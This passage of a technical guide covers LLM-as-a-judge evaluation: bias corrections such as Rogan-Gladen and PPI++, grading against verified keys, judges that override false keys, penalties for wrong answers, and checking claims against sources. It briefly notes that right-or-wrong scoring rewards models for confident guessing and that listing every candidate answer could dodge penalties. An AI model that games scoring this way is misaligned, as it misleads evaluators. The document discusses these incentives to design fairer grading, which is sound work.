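variance = [S(1 − S)/n + (1 − θ)² × F(1 − F)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁]/J²

S is the score on n answers, F is the false-positive rate measured on m₀ wrong answers, and s is the sensitivity measured on m₁ correct ones. With 1,000 unlabelled answers, 100 labelled wrong ones and 100 labelled correct ones, B's corrected accuracy has a standard error of 0.062, or a 95% margin of about 12 points either way.

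But people have now labelled 200 of B's answers. If they chose those answers at random, the developer could ignore the judge and count how many are correct. The standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.5/200) = 0.035, just over half as large.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge does better than this simple count, assuming an unlimited supply of unlabelled answers. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where the model being judged is right half the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than most. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

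### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same labels to estimate how much too high or too low the judge's average is, rather than to estimate the two error rates. It then subtracts that bias from the average.

For B, the judge first marks the large unlabelled set and gets an average of 0.70. People then label a random sample of 200 of B's other answers, which the judge also marks. Suppose 100 are correct. The judge passes 95 of these and 45 of the wrong ones, so its average on the sample is 140/200 = 0.70, while the true average is 0.50. It is therefore 0.20 too high, and the estimate is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. In general,

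estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled answers + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labelled ones

The method doesn't divide by J, so a weak judge doesn't magnify the sampling error. It also works for scores on a continuous scale, unlike Rogan-Gladen in its usual form.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled answers − judge's average on the sample)

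With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it is a count of the human labels. The developer sets λ to the value that minimizes the variance. That value is close to zero for a judge that is little better than chance.

For pass-or-fail grades, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that in large samples the best λ amounts to replacing each verdict with the probability that an answer with that verdict is correct. About 68% of B's answers that the judge passes are correct, as are 8% of those it fails, so the estimate for B is 0.70 × 0.68 + 0.30 × 0.08 = 0.50. The paper also proves that ordinary PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect.

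The next table applies these variance formulas to the two invented models. Each has 200 randomly chosen labelled answers and 1,000 unlabelled ones. The last column treats the two models' errors as independent.

| Method | Standard error, A | Standard error, B | Standard error, A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.035 | 0.062 | 0.071 |
| PPI | 0.028 | 0.035 | 0.045 |
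| PPI++ | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.039 |

A's true lead is 0.10, so the standard error must be about 0.05 or less to show that the lead is above zero. With 400 human labels, the Rogan-Gladen estimate would usually be too imprecise to show this. The same labels used without the judge would be just about precise enough.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on real Arena votes, treating the voters' choices as the truth. They used GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and kept about 10% of the votes as labels, or 41 to 49 per pair of models. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen, nearly the whole scale, and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. The 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval about 0.25 wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing. This is unsurprising given that their J was between 0.14 and 0.46.

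### Choosing between the two corrections

PPI works only if the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under test. Suppose the developer takes B's labelled answers from an easier set of questions, so that 120 of the 200 are correct. The judge passes 114 of those and 36 of the 80 wrong ones. PPI gives 0.70 + (0.60 − 0.75) = 0.55, which is too high. Rogan-Gladen still gives 0.50, because the judge's error rates are the same on the easier questions as on the test questions. Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan-Gladen because developers often label one set of answers and keep using it as the test questions change.

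Its weakness is that it assumes the error rates don't change. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length and style can change them, and suggest measuring the rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, then correcting each group before combining them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* also has a version that lets the error rates differ between groups of answers.

So PPI++ is the better choice whenever people can label a fresh random sample of the model's own answers. Rogan-Gladen is useful when J is high and the labelled answers come from the same model but contain a different share of correct ones. Neither method is safe to use with labelled answers from a model that writes differently.

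*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the effect borrowed labels can have. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. The judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. These are the results for biology, with Mistral Large as the judge.

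| Estimate | Gemma | Qwen | Gemma's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, each model's own rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

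Correcting Gemma's score with Qwen's error rates more than doubled the error in the raw comparison, and the interval excluded the true value by a wide margin. PPI++ used the same number of labels and put the models in the right order, although it exaggerated the lead. The judge was too poor at this task. Its J on Gemma's answers was 0.09, which could have been due to chance.

The reversal came mainly from correct answers that the judge failed, whereas in the invented example it comes mainly from false positives. The judge passed about 75% of Gemma's correct answers and 99% of Qwen's, but its pass rates for wrong answers were closer, at about 65% for Gemma and 61% for Qwen. A developer therefore has to measure both rates for each model.

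Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between the models, with confidence intervals. A clear difference rules out using the same error rates for both models, but sharing them can still mislead when there is no clear difference. In mathematics, the two models were almost exactly tied, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

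### A limit on what any correction can save

Dorner and colleagues showed that there is a limit to how many human labels a judge can save. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, an unbiased correction can make n human labels at most as useful as n/(1 − ρ²) labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. PPI++ reaches this limit.

Their main theorem covers a judge that grades at least half of a model's answers correctly but is no more accurate than the model itself. In that case, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of labels a developer needs, for example from 1,000 to 500. The theorem assumes pass-or-fail grades, a random sample of labels and an unbiased method that uses only the judge's verdicts and the labels.

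A judge that passes every answer is as accurate as the model it grades, but its verdicts provide no information. A judge that is no more accurate than the model may still catch some errors, but it wrongly fails at least as many correct answers as the number of errors it catches.

This matters most for frontier models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues give an extreme case with yes-or-no questions. Suppose the judge uses its own answers as the key, and every model correctly answers all the questions that the judge does. Any further correct answer then contradicts the judge and lowers the model's score, so the ranking is exactly reversed. Human labels can correct this, but the developer will need nearly as many as it would without the judge.

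In their experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on MT-Bench, the gain from pass-or-fail judging stayed below a factor of two except when the best models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, the gain was often far smaller. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, but the limit still applies to newer judges if the models they grade have improved as much.

The two invented models fall outside the theorem's condition. The judge grades about 89% of A's answers correctly, while A answers about 60% of questions correctly. For B, the figures are 75% and 50%. By the formula with ρ, the judge could make A's labels worth about 2.5 times their number, but B's only 1.4 times. Larger savings are therefore possible outside the condition, but not guaranteed. Dorner and colleagues also prove a more general bound for PPI, under which a judge that makes half as many mistakes as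 the model, for example, can make the labels worth at most four times their number. Savings above a factor of two are therefore realistic where checking is much easier than answering, as it can be when the judge has a verified key.

### Draw, label and refresh the sample

Before labelling the sample, the developer should settle on the judge's version and prompt and check that its verdicts are usable. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 210 short answers against checklists and could not read the verdicts for 30 of them. All 30 answers came from three questions, and for two of those questions, none of the verdicts could be read. Dropping such answers without saying so changes what the score measures.

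The developer then picks questions at random and has people label every model's answer to each one. Using the same questions for all the models removes some of the noise from the comparison. The sample should include answers that the judge passed, because all false positives are among them. To find more false positives, the developer can label extra passed answers, but must then calculate the share that is correct separately for passed and failed answers, and weight each share by the size of its group in the full set.

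A sample of 200 answers per model is a reasonable start, and halving the margin of error takes four times as many. For a model with 95% accuracy, 200 random answers will include only about ten errors, too few to measure a false-positive rate. The labels alone would still give that model's accuracy with a standard error of about 0.015.

The people labelling the answers need whatever establishes the truth, such as the source documents, and shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or what the judge decided. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) proposes this kind of check for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Experts would grade independently without seeing the judge's scores, and the developer would keep a judge only if it agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. The team has not yet carried out this stage.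 Cheaper labels aren't worth the savings if the people who provide them make many mistakes, since Dorner and colleagues' limit applies to crowdworkers as well as language models.

Statistics that need no labels can't replace a labelled sample. Zhu calculated a standard measure of a test's internal consistency from the judge's verdicts and got 0.522. Verdicts with no errors gave 0.523, so you can learn almost nothing about the judge from this measure. The labels showed that the judge passed 10.4% of the checklist points that were missing from an answer and failed only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so the developer would know which items to rewrite.

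Because errors cluster by question, Zhu calculated the margins of error by resampling whole questions. A program draws questions at random with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these results form the confidence interval. For a corrected score, the program should resample the labelled and unlabelled questions separately and keep the models' answers to each question together.

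A developer who changes the judge doesn't need new labels, because the new judge can mark the answers people have already labelled. But if the developer used those labels to improve the judge's prompt, they need a fresh sample to measure the result. Each new or retrained model also needs its own labels, particularly if it writes differently from the last one. When only the questions change, PPI needs a new random sample, while Rogan-Gladen can keep the old one if the judge's error rates haven't changed. A small batch of new labels can test this, but only roughly. With 50 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 0.45 has a standard error of 0.07, so a rise to 0.55 could easily go unnoticed.

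## Grade short answers against a verified key

Correcting a judge's scores takes new human labels for each new model. When a question has one short, settled answer, people can check that answer once, and a program or an LLM judge can then compare every model's answer with it. Good writing affects this grade much less, because a wrong date is still wrong in a well-organised paragraph.

### Write the question and the key together

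*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know the facts needed to teach children to read, using 135 questions about Kiswahili and 137 about English. One question asks for the Kiswahili term for the negated form of a verb, and the accepted answer is "ukanusho".

A language model drafted the questions from curricula, teachers' guides and pupils' books, and recorded where the sources support each answer. Another prompt checked the drafts against 15 rules, such as that a question must not give away its own answer. People then read every question left after an automatic selection. For Kiswahili, a teaching expert dropped 12 of 150 questions and corrected 9. A native speaker who specialises in early literacy dropped 3 more and edited 10. Many of the rejected questions duplicated others, and some had more than one defensible answer.

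A developer can often repair a question of the latter kind by specifying the level of detail. "When was she born?" allows a year, a month or a full date, while "In what year was she born?" allows only a year. If the answer can change over time, the question should include a date.

The key also needs every acceptable form of the answer. The native speaker's edits mainly added correct answers that were missing from the list. Trial runs can also reveal such gaps. Lelièvre and colleagues noticed some because many models kept giving the same valid synonym, which the judges had marked wrong. Models can also share a mistake, so a person should check a common answer before adding it to the key.

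The judge then receives the question, the model's answer and the accepted answers, and decides only whether the model's answer matches one of them. Its instructions allow differences in capital letters, hyphens and spacing, but not synonyms missing from the list. The researchers removed the model's reasoning first so that the judge saw only the final answer. Three judges from different companies all agreed on 97.0% of the Kiswahili short answers and 92.1% of the English ones, and a majority vote settled the rest.

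For multiple-choice questions, a program looked for the chosen letter, and an LLM judge read any response the program couldn't interpret. Leaving those responses out, though simpler, can inflate a weak model's score. Qwen3-1.7B chose correctly in 53.6% of the 97 English responses that the program could read, but in only 48.9% of all 137.

### Why matching is easier than judging

With a verified key, a judge only has to determine whether two short texts, such as "2.00" and "$2", mean the same thing, rather than recall the answer or work it out.

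Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, measured the difference on 1,000 questions whose answers are numbers, mathematical expressions, multiple-choice options or short phrases. Each question comes with one correct and one wrong response, and at least two people labelled each response. The judge marks one response at a time. Half are correct, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and guessing would give 50%.

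| Judge | Accuracy with the key | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.2% | 44.5% |

A 4-billion-parameter judge with the key was about 12 points more accurate than a 235-billion-parameter judge without it. The smallest judge gained nothing from the key, so matching answers to it still requires some ability.

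In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that matching takes little knowledge of the subject. They trained a small model to decide whether an answer matches a key. When they retrained it without the questions, its accuracy stayed at 93.9% in mathematics and fell only from 97.7% to 97.3% on multiple-choice tests. On questions about a passage, it fell from 89.2% to 84.2%, presumably because the question helps determine how much the answer must include. They also found that LLM judges with a key became no more accurate when they reasoned first. On JudgeBench, where judges have no key, reasoning had raised one small model's accuracy by 18 points.

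Kumar and colleagues found that a reference summary was a poor substitute for a news article, but that on questions with a single answer, a reference answer helped the judge more than background knowledge did. On 500 pairs of correct and wrong answers from HaluEval, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither, 0.852 with the background knowledge, and 0.919 with the reference answer alone.

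Kumar and colleagues caution that part of this gain is mechanical. The correct answers in the set repeat the reference, so they are easy to recognise. The judge marked only 4.4% of them wrong with the reference, compared with about 15% with the background knowledge. Wrong answers are a fairer test, and the judge caught 88.2% of those with the reference and 85.0% with the background knowledge. The test also can't reveal a faulty key, because a wrong reference would make the label wrong too. The recheck of some HaluEval answers described in an earlier section found labels that the evidence didn't support.

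### Exact match, a trained matcher or an LLM judge

The simplest grader is a program that finds the final answer and compares it with the key character by character. It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same answer the same grade, but it rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the key.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared exact match with human labels on 141 short answers. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepted any answer containing the key, rejected 19 correct answers and accepted two wrong ones.

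These rejections can affect some models much more than others. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues asked 36 models to end each response with "Final answer:" and the answer. Llama 3 70B used a format that the program couldn't read in more than 60% of its responses to open mathematics questions, and its measured accuracy was 30 points too low. On multiple-choice tests, Qwen3-32B fell about 18 places in the ranking of the 36 models, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B rose six. Rigid matching can therefore also reward presentation, in this case following a formatting instruction.

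BERT-as-a-Judge, a trained matcher with 210 million parameters, is more tolerant. It returns only the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers trained it on about a million examples, each with a question, an answer, a key and a verdict from a larger language model. The next table compares it with two LLM judges and with a set of rules that use exact match for multiple choice, word overlap for answers drawn from a passage, and Math-Verify for mathematical expressions.

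| Benchmark | Program rules | BERT-as-a-Judge | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 88.1% | 98.5% | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| SQuAD v2 (passage) | 72.3% | 89.3% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| DROP (passage) | 77.0% | 88.2% | 89.5% | 92.5% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 94.4% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 73.3% | 93.7% | 93.6% | 94.1% |

The matcher's biggest lead over the LLM judges is on SQuAD v2, one of the datasets it was trained on. Both judges did better than the matcher on DROP, which was not in its training data. The same language model supplied the training and test labels, so the matcher may also have learned some of that model's labeling biases. People agreed with 97.5% of the labels in a sample, so this probably doesn't explain the large gap between the matcher and the program rules.

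The matcher takes about 0.2 seconds per answer on an Apple M1 laptop chip, or 33 minutes for 10,000 answers. Training took about 20 hours of processor time in total across eight graphics processors, and two hours were enough for multiple choice and mathematics. Feng and colleagues paid about $0.0008 per answer for an LLM judge with a key, or $8 for 10,000. An LLM judge is therefore cheap enough for a single evaluation, and it needs no training. The matcher makes more sense for a pipeline that grades millions of answers or can't send them to another company. Its developers tested it mainly in English and only on answers that are clearly right or wrong.

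A developer can also pass every exact match and send only the rejected answers to an LLM judge. This works because exact match rarely passes a wrong answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried a narrower combination, in which the matcher was used only when the program couldn't find a final answer. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests rose only from 88.8% to 90.5%, compared with 97.7% for the matcher alone. Most of the errors occurred later, when the program compared the answer it had found to the key.

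LLM judges still make mistakes on difficult matches. Yan and colleagues built a harder test, VerifyBench-Hard, from 1,000 responses on which five strong judges had split three to two. Of these, 709 are wrong, so a grader that rejected everything would score 70.9%. GPT-4o scored 72.6% and Math-Verify 76.0%. Two models tied for the best score at 87.9%: gpt-oss-120b and CompassVerifier-32B, which was trained for this task. On numerical answers, Math-Verify did about as well as the best judge.

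In both tests, judges often marked answers wrong for listing the right values in a different order or leaving an expression unsimplified. Yan and colleagues also observed that larger models tended to pass wrong responses, which is why the hard set contains so many of them. A key reduces false positives but doesn't eliminate them, so a developer still needs to label a sample.

### When the key is wrong

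A grader that matches answers to the key perfectly will still mark correct answers wrong wherever the key is wrong. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and a model can score higher only by repeating some of the key's mistakes. These errors matter most when the best models' scores are a point or two apart.

GPT-4 wrote the reference answers to MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues had to correct 15 of the 40 they used.

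In the same study, the judges agreed with the experts less when given subtly wrong references than when given none. A reference from an unrelated question did not reduce agreement, with a kappa of 0.50 compared with 0.46 for no reference. The judges apparently disregarded a key that was obviously irrelevant but followed a plausible wrong one, mostly by marking correct answers wrong. Skimming the keys to see whether they seem reasonable is therefore a poor check, and somebody has to work through the question or consult a source.

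If several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key may be wrong, so those questions are good ones to check first. Lelièvre and colleagues kept the questions that no model in a trial panel had answered correctly and flagged them for the expert reviewer. Some of these will be hard but good questions, so a developer shouldn't delete them automatically.

### When the key is incomplete

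Feng and colleagues looked for correct answers missing from the keys of EVOUNA, a collection of answers that five systems gave to general-knowledge questions. Two people looked up the facts for each of 400 answers, and a third settled their disagreements. From this sample, the researchers estimate that about 30% of the answers marked wrong in EVOUNA are factually correct, while about 4% of those marked correct are wrong.

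An LLM judge that sees only the key inherits these gaps. FactForm, the grader that Feng and colleagues developed, looks for evidence beyond the key. A language model writes search queries from the question alone, so a wrong answer can't steer the search towards passages that seem to support it. The system then retrieves passages from Wikipedia and condenses them into a short note.

The judge then fills in a form with fixed choices, and a program turns them into a score from 0 to 1. An answer that matches the key gets full credit on the form. If the answer doesn't match, the program gives it 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it. If the note does neither, an answer that partly matches the key gets partial credit, and one that differs from the key gets at most 0.75, based on the judge's own knowledge. A serious error elsewhere in the answer cuts the credit by three quarters.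 The judge's estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct makes up the last tenth of the final score.

| Grader | Average credit for wrong answers | Average credit withheld from correct answers | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 |
| LLM judge with the key, pass or fail | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

FactForm has the lowest overall error because it withholds much less credit from correct answers, but it gives wrong answers nearly three times as much credit as the ordinary LLM judge does. The ordinary judge is therefore the better choice for a developer who mainly wants to avoid false positives.

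FactForm costs about $0.0034 per answer, four times as much as a judge with only the key. Its advantage depends on the material and on the judge model. On an earlier set of answers that the researchers used to design it, the ordinary judge had the lower error (0.046 versus 0.069). With GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge instead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, FactForm's overall error was no lower than that of the graders that used only the key.

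Using the retrieved evidence to improve the key may be more efficient. The developer collects the rejected answers, searches for evidence on the most frequent ones, and has a person decide which to add. The developer can then grade every later model against the longer list with no extra work per answer.

### When the judge overrules the key

A correct and complete key doesn't help if the judge ignores it. *Judging Against the Reference* tested this by giving 13 judges false keys, made by replacing the correct answers to questions from four datasets. Some replacements were random names or terms of the same type, and others were plausible, such as another goalkeeper in place of a famous one. The researchers kept only replacements that contradicted what the judges believed.

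For each question, they prepared one response that agreed with the true key and one that agreed with the false key. The judge had to pass whichever response matched the key in its prompt, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. These are the results for SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Judge | True key | Random false key | True key | Plausible false key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
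| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

The two columns for the true key differ because each kind of replacement left a different set of questions. The drop was steepest for responses that agreed with the false key, which the judges often marked wrong even though they matched it. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with the judge's own belief. The judges could evidently match responses to a key, but made mistakes when the key contradicted their beliefs.

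Changing the prompt helped only partly. When GPT-4o graded SciQ answers against random false keys, a more explicit instruction reduced its loss from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, although reasoning helped slightly when the false key was plausible. Switching the judge to GPT-5 helped more, with a loss of at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets.

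In real use, a judge that overrules a false key may help the developer. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges identify a wrong reference and still grade the answer correctly. Overruling the key causes errors when the key is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date, or when the correct answer holds only within a story or a company's rules. But the judges followed the key more readily on facts that change quickly, so outdated knowledge may cause fewer errors than the SciQ results suggest.

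Kumar and colleagues suspect that a judge shown the question generates its own answer and grades against that. In their tests on HaluEval, a judge with no reference answer marked 54% of the correct answers wrong when given the question, but only 20% when given the answer alone. The prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not account for the whole gap. Leaving the question out of the matching prompt may still help in mathematics and multiple choice, where BERT-as-a-Judge lost little or no accuracy without it.

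A developer can check a judge for this fault with about 50 questions from the pipeline. They replace each key with a false one, write a response that agrees with it, and count how many the judge fails. A judge that fails many of them is grading at least partly from memory.

### Score "I don't know"

A key lets a grader distinguish a wrong answer from no answer, but right-or-wrong marking gives both zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this is one reason models keep inventing facts. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Under right-or-wrong marking, even a guess with a one in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the vast majority of current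 evaluations mark answers this way.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. If a model has a probability p of being right, then

expected score for answering = p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With k = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with k = 3, when it is more than 75% sure. The prompt has to state the penalty, because the best threshold depends on it.

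Kalai and colleagues describe two similar models, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. In an invented example with 100 questions, both models know 60 answers. On the other 40, Model A replies "I don't know", while Model B guesses and gets 8 right and 32 wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0 | 60 | 68 |
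| 1 | above 0.50 | 60 | 36 |
| 3 | above 0.75 | 60 | −28 |

Model B ranks first only if the penalty is below 0.25. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which differs between a trivia game and a pharmacy. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring. They argue that a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh the many prominent benchmarks that reward guessing.

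A penalty works as intended only if the grader is accurate. If the grader makes mistakes, a model earns the point with probability

p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

and answering pays only when this probability is above k/(1 + k). Exact match had a sensitivity of 0.58 and a false-positive rate of zero on Feng and colleagues' 141 answers. With k = 3, even a model that is certain and right would expect 0.58 − 3 × 0.42 = −0.68 points, so its best policy would be never to answer. A lenient grader has the opposite effect. With the invented grader from the first section, which passes 98% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, the threshold falls from 0.75 to about 0.18, and the penalty no longer deters most guesses.

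Feng and colleagues used labels from an overly strict grader, exact match, to choose how to adjust the confidence that models stated. They then accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8. The adjustment led them to accept 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 and reject only 7.8 more wrong ones. On a new set of questions, the adjusted confidence was only slightly less accurate than the original, and the difference could have been due to chance.

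The grader therefore needs three verdicts (correct, wrong and no answer), and the developer should publish all three shares so that readers can apply their own penalty. Reporting only the accuracy on attempted questions would be misleading, since a model could score 100% by answering one easy question. The judge's instructions also need a rule for borderline replies. "I'm not sure, but I think it's Paris" commits to an answer, so it should be graded as an answer. A reply that lists several candidates doesn't commit to one, and FactForm gives it only a quarter of the credit on its form. If such replies earned full credit whenever one candidate matched the key, a model could avoid the penalty by listing every plausible answer.

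## Grade long answers against sources and expert criteria

A verified key works when a question has one short answer. Long answers, such as summaries, research reports and legal advice, can take many acceptable forms. Two good summaries of the same article may have hardly a sentence in common, so a grader that uses one as the key will mark the other down for being different. A grader can instead check each statement against the answer's source document, or mark the answer against criteria that experts wrote for that question. Checking against a source mainly catches false statements, while expert criteria can also catch omissions.

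### Check one claim at a time

Suppose a town council publishes this invented notice, with its sentences numbered:

1. The council approved the Mill Lane footbridge on 12 March.
2. The bridge will cost £2.4 million, and the county will pay half.
3. Work will start in September if the Environment Agency grants a flood permit.

A model summarises it as "The council has approved a new footbridge at Mill Lane. The county will cover half of the £2.4 million cost, and the project has already secured its flood permit." The summary reads well, and a reader could not detect the false claim from the wording alone.

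The grader splits the summary into claims that each make sense alone, so "its flood permit" becomes "the footbridge project's flood permit". For each claim, it finds the most relevant sentences in the source and checks whether they support it. If it flags a problem with a claim, it must cite the sentence it relied on.

| Claim | Relevant sentence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The council has approved a footbridge at Mill Lane | 1 | Supported |
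| The county will pay half of the £2.4 million cost | 2 | Supported |
| The footbridge project has its flood permit | 3 | Not supported: the permit is still a condition |

Two of the three claims pass, for an average of 0.67. Padding can raise this average, just as it can raise Arena's factual score. A developer who wants to keep such errors out should therefore fail any summary with an unsupported claim.

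Kumar and colleagues tested some of these steps on 166 answers from RAGTruth, the corpus that includes the second-floor question. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to find the errors that human annotators had marked.

| What the judge received | Marked errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| Only the three source sentences nearest to each claim | 90.8% | 3.73 |
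| The whole source, with numbered sentences and a required citation | 92.2% | 2.88 |

When the judge received only the nearest sentences, which made up 11% of the source, it still found 98% of the errors it had found with the full source, but it made slightly more false complaints. When it received everything except those sentences, false complaints nearly tripled, so the search step has to find the right passage. Requiring citations took fewer resources and removed about one false complaint in seven. A program can also check that each cited sentence exists.

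Giving the judge the wrong document is worse than giving it none. In another RAGTruth test, the judge made 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer without a source, 7.5 with the right source and 20.9 with a source from a different question. Hiding the right source among ten irrelevant documents did less harm and lowered recall, the share of real errors the judge finds, by at most five points.

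The checker can be smaller than a large language model. Kumar and colleagues also used a small entailment model, which only estimates whether one statement follows from another, and combined its results in a graph that linked claims to evidence. On 390 RAGTruth answers, it found about as many errors as the language model and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But it tended to reject paraphrases, and on a set of summaries that heavily reworded their sources, it wrongly flagged 92% of the correct ones.

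### A supported claim can be false

Claim checking tests whether a source supports a statement, but the source can be wrong or out of date. If the footbridge's cost rose to £3 million after the notice appeared, the claim about the cost would now be false but would still pass. The claim about the permit would fail even if the agency had granted the permit the next morning, making the claim true.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) compared citation support with accuracy in Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers at the top of its search results. They entered 3,611 health questions and used an open model called HallOumi to check the statements in each overview against the pages it cited. HallOumi found support for 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. It was stricter than the people who checked a sample, and correcting for this raised the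 estimate to 56.7%. One overview advised keeping a child awake after a bump to the head, but none of the cited pages included that advice.

GPT-4.1 then marked each overview against criteria written by physicians. The share of supported statements had almost no correlation with accuracy and completeness (0.01), and overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest. This may be because the model answers from memory and finds citations afterwards. HallOumi's mistakes would also weaken the measured correlation, so the true one could be stronger. Still, a developer can't use a support score in place of an accuracy score.

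Dates cause a similar problem, because an answer can correctly quote a law or technical standard that a newer one has replaced. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested judges on 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and new standards, and in some runs a line from a record of replacements. With a correct record, they caught nearly every outdated citation, as a simple lookup would have.

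The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 old standards as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro had caught 23 of these 24 outdated citations from the texts alone, but caught only one when it also had the faulty record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9 and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to 0. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma, but also brought back some false alarms about standards still in force. It may be safer to have a program do the lookup and let the judge compare the texts without seeing the result.

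If an answer comes with no source, the judge can look for one. *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) has a judge write a web query, summarise the results, note what is still missing and search again before grading. When GPT-4o mini graded its own answers to HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, searching raised its agreement with human graders from a kappa of 0.38 to 0.70. In 100 cases the researchers examined where the searching judge disagreed with people, it had misunderstood the question in 23 and found incomplete evidence in 15. These were answers to single questions, and a report with 40 claims could need 40 such searches.

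### A reference summary beside the article

Kumar and colleagues tested whether a judge does best when given both an article and a good reference summary of it. They used the news summaries mentioned earlier, 310 texts whose 632 sentences people had labelled. About half the sentences contained an error.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
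|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| A reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| The article and a reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Precision is the share of the judge's complaints that point to a real error. The article raised it from 0.544 to 0.739, but adding the reference lowered it to 0.579, removing 82% of the gain.

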